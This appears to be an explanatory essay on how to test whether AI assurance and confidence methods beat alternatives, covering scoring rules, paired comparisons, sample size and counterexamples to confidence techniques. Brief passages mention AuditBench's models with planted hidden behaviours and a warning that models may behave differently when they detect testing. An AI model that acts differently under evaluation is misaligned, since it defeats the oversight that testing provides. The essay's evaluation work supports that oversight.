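# Testing whether an AI assurance or confidence method beats its alternatives on average

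## Why worked examples cannot show that a method is better on average

An assurance method is a procedure for finding, reducing or ruling out danger in a system, such as an audit, a test suite or a safety argument. A confidence method is a procedure that states, as a number or a grade, how strongly someone should believe a claim or an output. Examples include software that computes 87% confidence in the safety of a control system and a routine that makes a language model attach a probability to each of its answers. People who propose these methods often support them with a worked example, in which the method gives a sensible result on a small case. But a regulator or developer choosing a method needs to know whether it does better than the alternatives over the range of cases where it will be used.

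Many of these methods operate on an assurance case (also called a safety case), which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a NASA memorandum, trace the practice to a British committee of the 1970s. The committee observed that fixed safety rules encouraged thoughtless compliance and were often out of date by the time they took effect. Britain therefore required operators to assess their own risks and justify their controls, and later extended the approach to offshore oil and gas and to railways.

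*Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2012) compares an assurance case with a court case, where lawyers present evidence and argue why it supports their claim. Its smallest example has a top claim, that the system is safe, and two lower claims, that its makers have eliminated hazard A and that they have eliminated hazard B. Evidence supports the lower claims. If the system were an AI agent that answers customers' emails, hazard A might be disclosing one customer's data to another, hazard B might be issuing an unauthorised refund, and the evidence might be a set of test results. The argument assumes, without stating it, that an agent free of these two hazards is safe.

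Goodenough and colleagues call a reason to doubt such an argument a defeater. A report of a real leak would be a rebutting defeater, because it would contradict the top claim. Evidence that the testers had run an older version of the agent would be an undermining defeater, because it would remove the support for a lower claim. A third hazard that nobody listed would be an undercutting defeater, because the top claim could be false even though both lower claims were true.

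Now suppose an assessor has 95% confidence in the claim about hazard A and 80% in the claim about hazard B. One confidence method might multiply the figures and report 76% for the top claim, another might average them and report 87.5%, and a third might take the lower figure, 80%. Each result looks reasonable, and the example doesn't show which, if any, matches how often systems with such arguments turn out to be safe. Goodenough and colleagues also ask whether confidence measures how likely a claim is to be true or how justified someone is in believing it. Observed outcomes can check a measure of likelihood much more directly than a measure of justification.

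### What a single example can establish

Graydon and Holloway reviewed twelve proposals for quantifying confidence in safety arguments and found that many of the papers tried the technique on a specimen fragment of an argument and obtained a plausible figure. If the claim is that a technique always gives trustworthy results, one untrustworthy result refutes it. A weaker claim is that the technique is imperfect but gives better results on average than the plausible alternatives. A single example can neither refute nor confirm this claim, because the average depends on how the good and bad cases balance. Graydon and Holloway conclude that confirming it takes controlled experiments or historical studies, and that the people who propose the technique are responsible for producing them. They grant that the weaker claim could well be true of some technique. To show that it is, someone would have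 to measure how accurately typical analysts assess typical arguments using the technique.

A worked example seldom includes the result that an alternative method would have given on the same case. It also seldom has a ground truth, meaning a fact against which to score the verdict, such as a flaw planted on purpose or a later failure. Without one, readers can judge only whether the verdict is plausible, not whether it is correct. The author also chose the example. Suppose a poor method returns a sensible-looking answer on only 30% of arguments. An author who tries it on ten unrelated arguments has a 97% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of finding at least one worth publishing. Readers would see a good example whether the method was good or poor, so seeing one should hardly change their opinion of the method.

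A worked example can favour a method even if its authors don't intend it to. *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science* (Rae, Provan and colleagues, 2020) lists circumstances that may affect how well a safety method works: whether its users are researchers or practitioners, whether they are its creators or trained outsiders, whether the example is special or typical, how much time and money the users have, and how complete their information is. In a worked example, researchers apply the method to a case that was chosen to suit it, is smaller and simpler than a real project, and comes with better information. Nearly every circumstance is therefore more favourable than it would be in industry.

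The manifesto says worked examples can show roughly how much effort a method takes and whether it can produce a particular result at all, for instance whether a hazard model can describe a hazard that engineers already know about. One case can settle these claims because they are only about what is possible. A single case would also be evidence that one method is better on average if somebody drew it at random, ran both methods on it and knew the right answer, but it would be a sample of one.

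### The parts of a comparative claim

"Better on average" has a definite meaning only once someone has fixed four things. The case population is the set of systems, arguments or outputs over which to take the average. The baseline is the alternative: unaided judgement, current practice or a simple rule. The outcome is whatever counts as doing well or badly, such as flaws found or wrong verdicts given. The cost is what each side spends in staff time, computing and money to reach its verdict. With these in place the average advantage of a method is

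average advantage = E[loss of baseline] − E[loss of method]

where E stands for the expected value, the mean over the case population, and the loss is a number that grows with the harm an error does. A positive result favours the method. Since people apply most of these methods, and apply them with varying skill, the mean has to run over the analysts as well as the cases.

Suppose that the outcome is a decision to accept or reject a system. Two errors are possible, and they seldom cost the same. A wrong acceptance puts a dangerous system into use. A wrong rejection delays or loses a safe one. Write p for the share of systems that are dangerous, m for the share of dangerous systems that a method wrongly accepts, f for the share of safe systems that it wrongly rejects, and C_A and C_R for the costs of the two errors. Then

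E[loss] = p × m × C_A + (1 − p) × f × C_R

Suppose 10% of systems are dangerous. A strict new method wrongly accepts 10% of the dangerous systems and wrongly rejects 30% of the safe ones. The baseline's rates are 30% and 10%. The average advantage of the new method is 0.02 × C_A − 0.18 × C_R, where C_A is the cost of a wrong acceptance and C_R is the cost of a wrong rejection. If the two costs are equal, the baseline is better, with errors on 12% of systems against 28%. If a wrong acceptance costs more than nine times as much as a wrong rejection, the new method is better, even though it makes more than twice as many errors. A paper that reports only the percentage of correct verdicts therefore implicitly treats the two costs as equal.

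Testing a confidence method also requires a rule for turning its number into a decision, because the number leads to a loss only when somebody acts on it. If q is the stated probability that the system is dangerous, accepting the system has the lower expected loss when q is below C_R / (C_A + C_R), where C_A is the loss from a wrong acceptance and C_R the loss from a wrong rejection. If C_A is fifty times C_R, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%, so an assessor who is 80% confident that a system is safe should reject it. Graydon and Holloway complain that few of the papers they reviewed explain how a confidence figure should enter the decision, so a reader cannot tell whether 80% is too little, barely enough or plenty. Without that explanation, other researchers also cannot tell how to test the method.

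### Two methods and a changing mix of cases

The choice of case population alone can decide the result. Suppose method A finds 50% of the flaws in routine systems and 90% in complex ones, while method B finds 60% in both. If every system has the same number of flaws and s is the share of systems that are complex, A finds (50 + 40s)% of the flaws on average.

| Share of complex systems | Flaws found by A | Flaws found by B |
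|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 60% |
| 10% | 54% | 60% |
| 20% | 58% | 60% |
| 25% | 60% | 60% |
| 50% | 70% | 60% |
| 100% | 90% | 60% |

An organisation with 20% complex systems should prefer B, by 60% to 58%. A does better only where complex systems make up more than a quarter of the total. A paper proposing A might still demonstrate it on a complex system, where A does best, and report 90% against 60%. Those figures would be true, but a reader with a mostly routine workload like this one who switched from B to A because of them would find fewer flaws.

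The result in the table depends on the assumptions that flaws are evenly spread across systems and that all missed flaws do equal harm. Changing either assumption can reverse the result. If complex systems contain twice as many flaws as routine ones, the 20% of systems that are complex contain a third of the flaws, and A finds 63% of all flaws, which is more than B finds. The claim therefore has to state whether the average is over systems or over flaws. If flaws are evenly spread but a missed flaw does more harm in a complex system, A has the lower expected harm once such a miss does more than one and a third times as much harm as a miss in a routine system.

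### When one rare error dominates

An average weighs errors by how often they happen and how much they cost, and in safety work a single improbable error can outweigh all the rest. Graydon and Holloway describe an imaginary system that illustrates the point, though they built it to probe one particular technique. It can fail in four ways. One failure has a frequency of one in a billion and a severity of a billion, so it contributes 1 to the expected harm (frequency times severity). The other three, two of them minor by comparison and one frequent but almost harmless, contribute 0.0102 between them. One failure thus carries 99% of the risk. (The memorandum prints the total as 10, apparently a slip, since the four terms add up to about 1.01.)

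A method that caught the three lesser failures and missed the grave one would score 75% on a count of failures found but leave nearly all the danger in place. A longer trial might not reveal this. If the frequencies are chances per use, a trial of a million uses has about a one in a thousand chance of including the grave failure, so the average loss would almost always look excellent whether the method was good or bad.

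Expected loss is still the right quantity for someone willing to accept a small chance of catastrophe in exchange for frequent small gains, provided that the loss includes the full harm of the catastrophe. Expected loss is hard to estimate from ordinary samples, but testers can partly get round this by planting grave flaws and reporting the results for them separately. Some decision-makers refuse that exchange. They can set a ceiling on the rate at which a method may miss catastrophic flaws, and compare averages only among the methods that stay below it. They can also judge each method by its worst class of case. By that standard, B is better than A whenever the population includes any routine systems, because A misses half the flaws in those systems and B misses at most 40% in either class. A claim to be better on average, however well supported, is not enough for these decision-makers to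 choose a method.

### Which baseline, and at what cost

The usual comparison is with unaided judgement. For five of the twelve techniques that Graydon and Holloway examined, the papers propose that analysts will judge more accurately with the technique than without it. Other papers in the set promise better communication or transparency without naming the alternative. Unaided judgement is often a weak baseline, and for a decision about adoption the relevant one is current practice. If an organisation already has an independent reviewer work through a checklist, it gains nothing from a method that is better than an engineer's first impression but worse than the checklist.

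Giving the same answer every time takes no effort and is surprisingly hard to beat on some measures. Graydon and Holloway mention always reporting medium confidence, which is perfectly repeatable but measures nothing. A constant answer can also be accurate. If 95% of the systems that reach an assessor are safe, a rule to accept everything is right 95% of the time, and an elaborate method that is right 93% of the time makes more errors. The best constant answer can change when one kind of error is worse than the other. Suppose a wrong rejection causes a loss of C_R and a wrong acceptance causes fifty times that. Accepting everything then has an expected loss of 2.5 × C_R per system, and rejecting everything has one of 0.95 × C_R. A method's verdicts are useful to this assessor only if their expected loss per system is below 0.95 × C_R.

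The remaining baseline is an alternative use of the same budget. One technique in the NASA review requires at least fifty-one elements of supporting argument for each item of evidence, and Graydon and Holloway note that a full-sized argument might cite evidence thousands of times. Spending those hours on something else might improve accuracy more. An equal-cost comparison gives both methods the same budget or adds each method's cost to its loss. Suppose a new method takes 40 hours per system and finds 60% of the flaws, while one reviewer takes 10 hours and finds 35%. Four reviewers would take the same 40 hours as the method. Together they would find 82% of the flaws (1 − 0.65⁴) if they miss flaws independently, but only 35% if they all miss the same ones, so the test has to include all four to show which option is better. For AI systems, the budget is often computing rather than staff time,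 so a confidence method that queries a model twenty times should be compared with an alternative that may also query it twenty times.

### How often safety research goes beyond examples

Several reviews have counted what safety researchers offer in support of their methods. *The state of practice in system safety research evaluation* (Rae, Nicholson and Alexander, 2010) classified two years of papers from the System Safety conference of the IET, a British engineering institution. It found a small group of observational papers with strong evaluation and a large body of papers that gave unevaluated guidance. Most of the latter did not contain enough information for someone else to evaluate the guidance later. A companion paper, *Matching research goals and methods in system safety engineering* (Alexander, Rae and Nicholson, 2010), also describes evaluation as a weakness of the field.

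The fullest count, in *Security Assurance Cases* (2020), covers assurance cases for security. Mohamad, Steghöfer and Scandariato searched three databases in January 2019, screened 8,440 results and analysed 51 papers. Fifteen papers had no validation at all. Of the other 36, 21 had an illustration, 11 a case study, three an experiment (about 6% of the 51 papers), and one an observation made during a design project. The reviewers reserved "case study" for work in an industrial setting, because authors so often apply the term to worked examples. In 31 of the 36 papers, the authors validated their own proposal without outsiders. The review had no category for whether a study ran an alternative method on the same cases, so even the three experiments may not have compared methods. *Towards Understanding and Applying Security Assurance Cases for Automotive Systems* (2024), which appears to restate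 the same review, suggests as one explanation that companies treat security data as sensitive, which makes realistic cases hard for researchers to obtain.

The picture is similar in neighbouring subjects. Alexander (2023), in *Exemplar papers for Reality-Based Safety Engineering*, cites a 2017 review by Vilela and colleagues of work that combines safety analysis with writing system requirements. Of the papers reviewed, 23% had a compelling empirical evaluation, 16% had none, and 54% consisted of students or academics applying a proposal to toy examples. He also cites a review by Martins and Gorschek of requirements work for safety-critical systems, in which 95% of the studies had only weak evidence that the techniques were usable in practice. Alexander set out to collect model papers for safety researchers to imitate, sorted by type of study. He distinguishes illustration from validation,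 which tries a method on realistic material in a research setting, and from evaluation, which examines how it works in real practice. He could find no good model of a paper that illustrates a new method and is suitably modest about it. He also knew of no truly good example of a study that tests rival theories against each other, and settled for a paper on staff turnover and company performance.

Rae and colleagues argue in their manifesto that academics spent twenty years elaborating a practice industry already had and hardly ever evaluated whether safety cases themselves make systems safer, although aviation, rail and nuclear power rely on them. Much of this criticism comes from a small group of researchers. Rae and Alexander each contributed to both 2010 papers and the manifesto, and Alexander compiled the 2023 collection. The counts by Mohamad and by Vilela come from other groups and agree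 with the criticism. All of these reviews deal with conventional engineering and software, and their figures are too old to cover the safety cases that AI developers now write.

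## How to score two methods and tell a real difference from chance

A trial of an assurance or confidence method produces a verdict or a probability for each case, which the testers compare with the ground truth. They need a score that rewards accurate assessment and a way to judge whether a difference in scores would persist in other cases from the same population. In an invented example that illustrates both, 5 of 100 systems failed. A confidence method gave 10 systems a 20% chance of failure, and 3 of those failed. It gave the other 90 a 2% chance, and 2 of those failed. The baseline gave every system a 5% chance.

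### Scoring verdicts

Suppose an assessor rejects the ten systems with the higher probability and accepts the rest. The detection rate, also called recall, is the share of failing systems that the assessor rejects, here 3 of 5, or 60%. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound systems that the assessor rejects, here 7 of 95, or 7.4%. Neither rate means much alone, because rejecting every system gives a detection rate of 100% and accepting every system gives no false alarms.

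Precision is the share of rejected systems that really are bad, here 3 of 10. It depends heavily on how common failure is. If only one system in a thousand failed and the other two rates stayed the same, precision would fall below 1%. Whether precision or recall matters more depends on the purpose. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a group of government bodies that test AI, gives the example of hiring software, where one firm may want high recall to avoid missing strong candidates and another may want high precision to filter out weak ones.

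If a wrong acceptance causes ten times the loss of a wrong rejection (C_R), an assessor minimises expected loss by rejecting any system with more than a 9% chance of failure. An assessor using the constant forecast therefore accepts every system and loses 0.50 × C_R per system. An assessor using the method rejects the ten and loses 0.27 × C_R per system, from two wrong acceptances and seven wrong rejections. The two forecasts lead to different decisions only if a wrong acceptance causes between 4 and 49 times the loss of a wrong rejection. Below that range, both forecasts lead the assessor to accept every system, and above it, to reject every system.

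### Scoring probabilities

When the costs are unknown or vary between users, testers can score the probabilities themselves. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a failure as 1 and a success as 0. Lower is better. The constant forecast scores 0.05 × 0.95² + 0.95 × 0.05² = 0.0475. The method scores

(3 × 0.8² + 7 × 0.2² + 2 × 0.98² + 88 × 0.02²) / 100 = 0.0416

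which is about 12.5% better.

The Brier score is proper, so assessors get the best (lowest) expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. If the true probability is p and the assessor states q, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The assessor can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when q equals p. *Generating Probabilities From Numerical Weather Forecasts by Logistic Regression* (2009) uses the second term to show that the score is strictly proper. Some natural-looking scores, such as the average absolute difference between forecast and outcome, are not proper. If 5% of systems fail, forecasting 5% for every system gives an average difference of 0.095, while forecasting 0% gives only 0.05. A tester who used this score would rank an assessor who declared every system perfectly safe above one who stated the correct failure rate.

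The log score, another proper score, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the assessor gave to what happened. On the 100 systems, the constant forecast scores 0.199 and the method scores 0.160, which is 19% better. The log score differs most from the squared error on confident mistakes. If a system fails after an assessor gave it a 2% chance of failure, the squared error is 0.960 and the log score is 3.9. If the assessor gave it a 0.2% chance, the squared error rises only to 0.996, but the log score rises to 6.2. A forecast of 0% would give an infinite log score. The log score is therefore better at exposing overconfidence about rare failures, but a single case can dominate its average.

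A Brier score means little without a baseline, because it depends on how common failure is. *PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark for predicting where language models will succeed, notes that a constant forecast equal to the base rate q scores q(1 − q). That is 0.0475 when 5% of systems fail and 0.25 when half do. If testers plant flaws in half their systems to get enough failures to study, the resulting Brier score does not apply to a population where 5% fail.

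### Calibration and discrimination

A method is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that about 20% of the systems it gives a 20% chance of failure go on to fail. It discriminates well if it gives failing systems higher probabilities of failure than sound ones. The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the ROC curve (AUC). To draw the curve, testers lower the threshold for rejection step by step and plot the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at each step. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen failing system has a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one, with ties counting as half. A constant forecast has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking has 1.

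The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a method can discriminate well and still be badly calibrated. Suppose another method picks out the same ten systems but gives them 90% and the remaining ninety 60%. It ranks the systems the same way as the first method, so its AUC is identical, but anyone who believed its figures would expect most of the systems to fail.

The Brier score reflects both properties. *Deep Probability Estimation* (2021) gives the standard way to split it. Group the cases by stated probability, and write N for the total number of cases, n_k for the number in group k, q_k for the probability stated for them and o_k for the share of them that failed. Then

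Brier score = (1/N) Σ n_k (q_k − o_k)² + (1/N) Σ n_k o_k (1 − o_k)

The first sum is the calibration term, which is zero when every stated probability equals the observed frequency. The second is the refinement term, which shrinks as each group gets closer to containing only failures or only successes. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) extends the split to all proper scores.

| Forecast | AUC | Calibration term | Refinement term | Brier score |
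|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% for all | 0.50 | 0.0000 | 0.0475 | 0.0475 |
| 20% for ten, 2% for ninety | 0.76 | 0.0010 | 0.0406 | 0.0416 |
| 90% for ten, 60% for ninety | 0.76 | 0.3364 | 0.0406 | 0.3770 |

The constant forecast is perfectly calibrated here but doesn't help choose between systems. Reporting only calibration can therefore make a useless method look excellent, while reporting only AUC can hide how inaccurate a method's probabilities are, as with the method in the last row, whose Brier score is about eight times as bad as the constant's. That method is still easier to repair than the constant forecast, because someone with data on other systems could learn to translate 90% into roughly 30% and 60% into roughly 2%, whereas no relabelling can make the constant forecast separate good systems from bad.

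Calibration is hard to check in small groups. Even if a 20% forecast is perfectly calibrated, three or more of ten systems will fail about a third of the time, so three failures are weak evidence that the forecast was too low.

### Comparing the methods case by case

A paired comparison runs both methods on the same cases and analyses the difference between their scores on each one. In the example, the difference is the baseline's squared error minus the method's, so a positive number means the method had the smaller error.

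| Systems | Baseline's squared error | Method's squared error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 that failed after a forecast of 20% | 0.9025 | 0.6400 | +0.2625 |
| 7 that were sound after a forecast of 20% | 0.0025 | 0.0400 | −0.0375 |
| 2 that failed after a forecast of 2% | 0.9025 | 0.9604 | −0.0579 |
| 88 that were sound after a forecast of 2% | 0.0025 | 0.0004 | +0.0021 |

The average of the 100 differences is 0.0059. Their standard deviation is 0.047, and dividing it by the square root of 100 gives a standard error of 0.0047. The usual 95% interval, the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, runs from −0.0033 to 0.0152. The method could be anywhere from 7% worse than the constant forecast to 32% better. Because the interval includes zero, the trial has not shown either that the method is better or that the two are equally good.

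Pairing helps because both forecasts have their largest errors on the same five systems. If the testers had tried each method on a separate sample of 100, the standard error of the difference would have been about 0.026, more than five times as large. They would need about thirty times as many systems for each method to match the paired trial's precision. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommended pairing in language-model testing for the same reason. In his illustration, the two models' scores have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, and pairing halves the variance of the difference. (The paper prints a reduction of a third, apparently by mistake, since its own formula gives a half.) The gain in the 100-system trial is far larger because the correlation there is 0.98.

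Pairing also applies to plain verdicts, where only the cases on which the methods disagree help show which is better. Suppose two auditors agree on 88 systems and disagree on 12, and the first is right on 9 of the 12. If they were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about 15% of the time.

The same 100 systems provide stronger evidence on whether the method can discriminate at all. If it had picked its ten systems at random, the chance of including three or more of the five failures would be about 0.7%, so it very probably has some ability to discriminate. To beat the constant forecast on the Brier score, its forecasts must also be close enough to the real chances of failure. A forecast of 20% has a lower expected squared error than one of 5% only for systems whose real chance of failure is above 12.5%, and three failures in ten do not rule out a lower rate.

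The interval is only approximate, because the formula assumes that averages follow a normal distribution, and most of the variation here comes from three systems. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue that the normal approximation suits benchmarks with thousands of cases but usually gives error bars that are much too small when there are fewer than a few hundred. Resampling the data (the bootstrap) is a common substitute, but Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found that bootstrap intervals were also often unreliable in simulated tests with fewer than 100 cases. His software does not compute any statistics for fewer than 15 cases.

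### How many systems a trial needs

The power of a trial is the chance that it detects a difference of a given size. For the usual 80% power and a 5% significance level, the required number of cases is about

n = 7.85 × s² / d²

where s is the standard deviation of the paired differences and d is the true average difference. With s = 0.047 and d = 0.0059 this gives about 500 systems, of which around 25 would fail. If the true difference were half as large, the trial would need about 2,000.

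A trial of 100 systems has only about a 24% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.0059. Significant results from small trials also tend to overstate the difference. Here, an observed difference must exceed 0.0092 to count as significant, more than one and a half times the true value. If journals publish mainly significant results, readers will see mostly overestimates. The International Network recommends calculating power in advance to choose the number of test items, and weighing power against cost.

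Such calculations are still uncommon in AI research. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and only 17.1% used random sampling for any of their test items. The lack of random sampling may be harder to fix, because an interval accounts for chance variation in a random sample but not for how unrepresentative a set of easily obtained cases might be.

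### When many results come from one system

The formulas above treat every case as independent, and 500 runs on one AI model are not 500 independent systems. If a method happens to suit that model, it will do well in all 500. Suppose testers run two methods 50 times on each of ten models, and the differences between runs on the same model have a correlation of 0.5. The number of independent cases that would give the same precision is

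500 / (1 + 49 × 0.5) ≈ 20

AuditBench, a collection of language models with hidden behaviours planted in them, has this structure, since many audits share a model.

Clustered standard errors account for correlations within each group. Miller computed them for three benchmarks that contain groups of related questions. For one with 9,622 questions about 588 passages of text, the clustered standard error was three times the naive one. For another it was only 10% larger, so testers have to measure the effect rather than assume it. Clustered standard errors are unreliable when there are only a few groups, as is usual when the groups are AI models.

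Results also vary randomly between runs. The same model can give different answers to the same prompt, and an auditor built on a model can reach different verdicts about the same system. Repeating each case and averaging the results reduces this noise but cannot remove the variation between cases. In Miller's example, where the questions' difficulty is evenly spread, two runs per question cut the variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of runs could cut it by more than two thirds. Buran and Čadek report in *Benchmarks as Random Variables* that repeated runs often vary more than a simple coin-toss formula predicts, especially for AI agents, so a tester who estimates the noise from that formula instead of from actual repeats will tend to be overconfident.

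Hierarchical models handle all these layers at once. They estimate an average for each model, task or domain, along with the spread between them, and pull the estimates for groups with little data towards the overall average. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes software for this, developed at the UK AI Security Institute and aimed partly at tests with fewer than 20 data points. In one demonstration, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly. A plain average over all the answers is about 78%, because most of the questions were about reasoning. The hierarchical model's overall estimate was midway between the two domains' scores. Which figure is more useful depends on the case population.

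*HiBayES* includes a questionable decision rule that treats two models as equivalent when the interval for one lies wholly inside the interval for the other. Testers who follow it can mistake a lack of data for evidence of equality. For example, a model tested on ten questions might have an interval from 30% to 90%, which would contain almost any precise result. It is safer to compute an interval for the difference and check whether it lies within a margin that the testers chose beforehand.

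Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) recommend a similar family of models in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's announcement, *New Report*, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, or performance on the particular questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, or performance on the full population of similar questions. Two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A claim that a method is better on average concerns the full population, so it needs the wider interval, the one for generalized accuracy. The NIST team tested 22 language models on three benchmarks and often obtained narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simpler methods did, but its approach requires more assumptions about the data.

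*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares four statistical approaches and finds that those that ignore the grouping in the data give biased estimates, which may show differences where none exist. Resampling whole groups corrects for this, but its estimates shifted a good deal with the amount of data. Hierarchical models gave the most stable estimates. The paper also promotes the *HiBayES* software, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence.

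### When a language model does the scoring

Many trials use a language model to judge whether an auditor's report is correct, after checking on a small sample that the model mostly agrees with people. Arawjo shows that running significance tests directly on these scores produces too many false positives, and that for many measures of agreement the risk is greatest when agreement is almost perfect. One likely reason is that a model can agree with people on nearly every case and still slightly favour, for example, longer reports. When its scores contain little other noise, that small bias will produce a statistically significant result in a large trial.

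Prediction-powered inference corrects for the judge's bias. Testers compute the result from the judge's scores on all cases, then add the average difference between human and judge scores (human minus judge) on a random subset that people also scored. Suppose the judge's scores put method A 4 points ahead of method B over 1,000 cases. On the 100 cases that people also scored, A leads by 5 points in the judge's scores and by 1 point in the human scores. The corrected lead is 4 + (1 − 5) = 0. The human-scored subset limits how precise the correction can be, and Arawjo sets the same minimum of 15 cases for that subset.

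### Many comparisons and flexible choices

A single test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of finding a difference where none exists. If no differences exist, twenty independent tests have a 64% chance of finding at least one. A trial can easily involve twenty tests when it compares several methods on several scores for several kinds of flaw. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Arawjo considers it too strict for methods tested on the same cases, because their results are correlated, and his software uses less strict corrections.

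Picking the best of several variants also tends to exaggerate its advantage. Suppose researchers try ten variants of a method on the 100 systems, none is any better than the constant forecast, and each difference has a standard error of 0.0047. If the errors are independent, the best variant will on average appear better by about 0.007, more than the 0.0059 in the example. The observed advantage is therefore much weaker evidence if the 20% and 2% came from the variant that happened to do best on these systems.

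Held-out cases, which nobody used to design or tune the method, guard against this. The baseline should also be set without using those cases. The constant forecast of 5% in the example equals the observed failure rate, which nobody could have known beforehand, but hindsight helps only slightly here, since a constant of 3% would have scored 0.0479. The International Network calls tuning on the cases used for the final result one of the most common and serious mistakes in drawing out a model's abilities. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using a few items for exploration, then 70–80% of the rest for tuning and 20–30% for the final evaluation. When failures are rare, this split can leave too few to evaluate, as setting aside 25 of the 100 systems would leave one or two failures to score. Published cases may also have been in an AI model's training data, and Bean and colleagues advise benchmark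 authors to keep some items private.

Preregistration means writing down the design and the analysis before collecting the data. For a comparison of methods, researchers should specify the case population, the baseline, the main score, any threshold for rejection, the number of cases, the grounds for excluding a case, and when the trial will stop. A team that tests for significance after each of five equal batches, and stops as soon as it finds a difference, has about a 14% chance of a false positive instead of 5%. Researchers can still run other analyses later, but preregistration lets readers see which ones they planned.

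### No failures in n trials

A method that misses nothing in a test may still have a miss rate above zero. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of no misses in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives an upper 95% confidence limit of about 3/n. If a method misses none of 100 dangerous systems, its true miss rate could still be about 3%. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 independent cases without a miss.

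Comparing two low miss rates takes even more cases. If one method misses one dangerous system in 1,000 and another misses one in 2,000, and each is tested on a separate sample, detecting the difference with 80% power takes about 47,000 dangerous systems per method. Two methods that each miss none of 100 dangerous systems could have very different miss rates.

The 3/n limit also assumes that the trials resemble real use. Thirty thousand runs on one version of a model support a claim about that version under those conditions, but provide little evidence about the next version. The International Network warns that a model may behave differently when something in the input suggests that it is being tested. If so, the failure rate in use may exceed 3/n however many trials the testers run.

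## What analysis and counterexamples can show

Anyone who knows the rules of a confidence method can work out the figure it gives for an argument without running a trial. If the figure is clearly wrong, the argument is a counterexample to the claim that the method always gives trustworthy results. Graydon and Holloway reviewed twelve techniques from fifteen papers and looked for counterexamples to each.

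### Three families of technique

Five of the twelve techniques use Bayesian networks, which are diagrams in which each node stands for something uncertain and arrows show which nodes depend on which. The analyst supplies probabilities for the bottom nodes and a table or formula for each node above them, and software calculates the rest. Denney, Pai and Habli drew one for an argument about a pitot probe, which measures an aircraft's airspeed. The network's bottom nodes include the reliability of the probe and the correctness of a software proof, and confidence in the safety claim is a weighted average of the nodes that feed into it. The other four techniques come from Guo, from Hobbs and Lloyd, from Zhao and colleagues, and from the SERENE project.

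Six techniques use Dempster–Shafer theory or a relative of it (Ayoub et al.; Cyra and Górski; Duan et al.; Guiochet et al.; Nair et al.; Zeng et al.). A probability of 50% can mean that the evidence is evenly balanced or that there is hardly any. Dempster–Shafer theory distinguishes the two by letting an assessor divide a total of 1 among belief that a claim is true, belief that it is false, and an uncommitted remainder. An assessor might state 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 when the evidence is balanced, and 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90 when there is almost none. The techniques differ in how they combine these figures at each step up the argument.

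Yamamoto's technique is the simplest. An analyst rates each item of evidence from −2 (strongly unsatisfied) to 2 (strongly satisfied), and each claim gets the weighted average of the ratings below it.

### Arguments from the underlying theory

Apart from an experiment by Cyra and Górski and a survey by Nair and colleagues, the main support Graydon and Holloway found was an appeal to the mathematics. Guo, for example, reasons that Bayesian networks quantify safety because they have a sound mathematical background. Bayes' theorem guarantees that the output follows from the inputs, but not that the inputs are right or that the network describes the system correctly.

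Nair and colleagues defend their technique more specifically, by listing axioms that it obeys. The technique uses evidential reasoning, a relative of Dempster–Shafer theory that spreads belief over grades from "very low" to "very high". For instance, if every premise is rated wholly "high", so is the conclusion, and if no premise has any belief at "low", neither does the conclusion. Graydon and Holloway reply that other rules obey the same axioms but give different answers. A plain average is one such rule. Suppose two premises have equal weight, one rated wholly "high" and the other 60% "high" and 40% "medium". The average puts 80% of the belief on "high", while evidential reasoning puts about 85% there. The axioms rule out some absurd methods, but they can't show which of these two figures is more accurate.

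### How Graydon and Holloway built their counterexamples

For each technique, they first tried to reproduce the original paper's example to make sure they understood the method. They then changed something in the example that should matter a great deal, or something that should not matter, and recalculated. Wherever possible, they kept the proposers' own weights, rules and argument structure so that a defender could not dismiss a bad result as a misuse of the technique.

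Graydon and Holloway found errors and omissions when they reproduced the examples, and a regulator could not have checked these calculations from the papers alone. Duan and colleagues agreed that one of their published parameters was wrong. The equations of Zeng and colleagues contained errors, so Graydon and Holloway had to work backwards from the results to find rules that matched. They also had to recover Denney and colleagues' unpublished weights by trial and error.

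Graydon and Holloway found counterexamples to nine of the techniques.

| Technique | Situation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ayoub and colleagues | One of twenty proofs turns out to be invalid | Sufficiency of the safety argument falls from 0.801 to 0.765 |
| Cyra and Górski | Modest doubts about most of twenty hazards, or almost no evidence about one | "Very low confidence" in both cases |
| Denney and colleagues | The airspeed probe fails more often than its limit allows | Most likely grade falls only from "high" to "medium" |
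| Duan and colleagues | A proof of the software succeeds but a test of it fails | 90% belief that the system is safe |
| Nair and colleagues | Two incompetent engineers have complete paperwork | Very high trust in their list of hazards |
| SERENE | The most frequent failure is catastrophic instead of trivial | No change |
| Yamamoto | An engineer thinks one of ten hazards is probably not under control | Rating falls from 2.00 to 1.85 |
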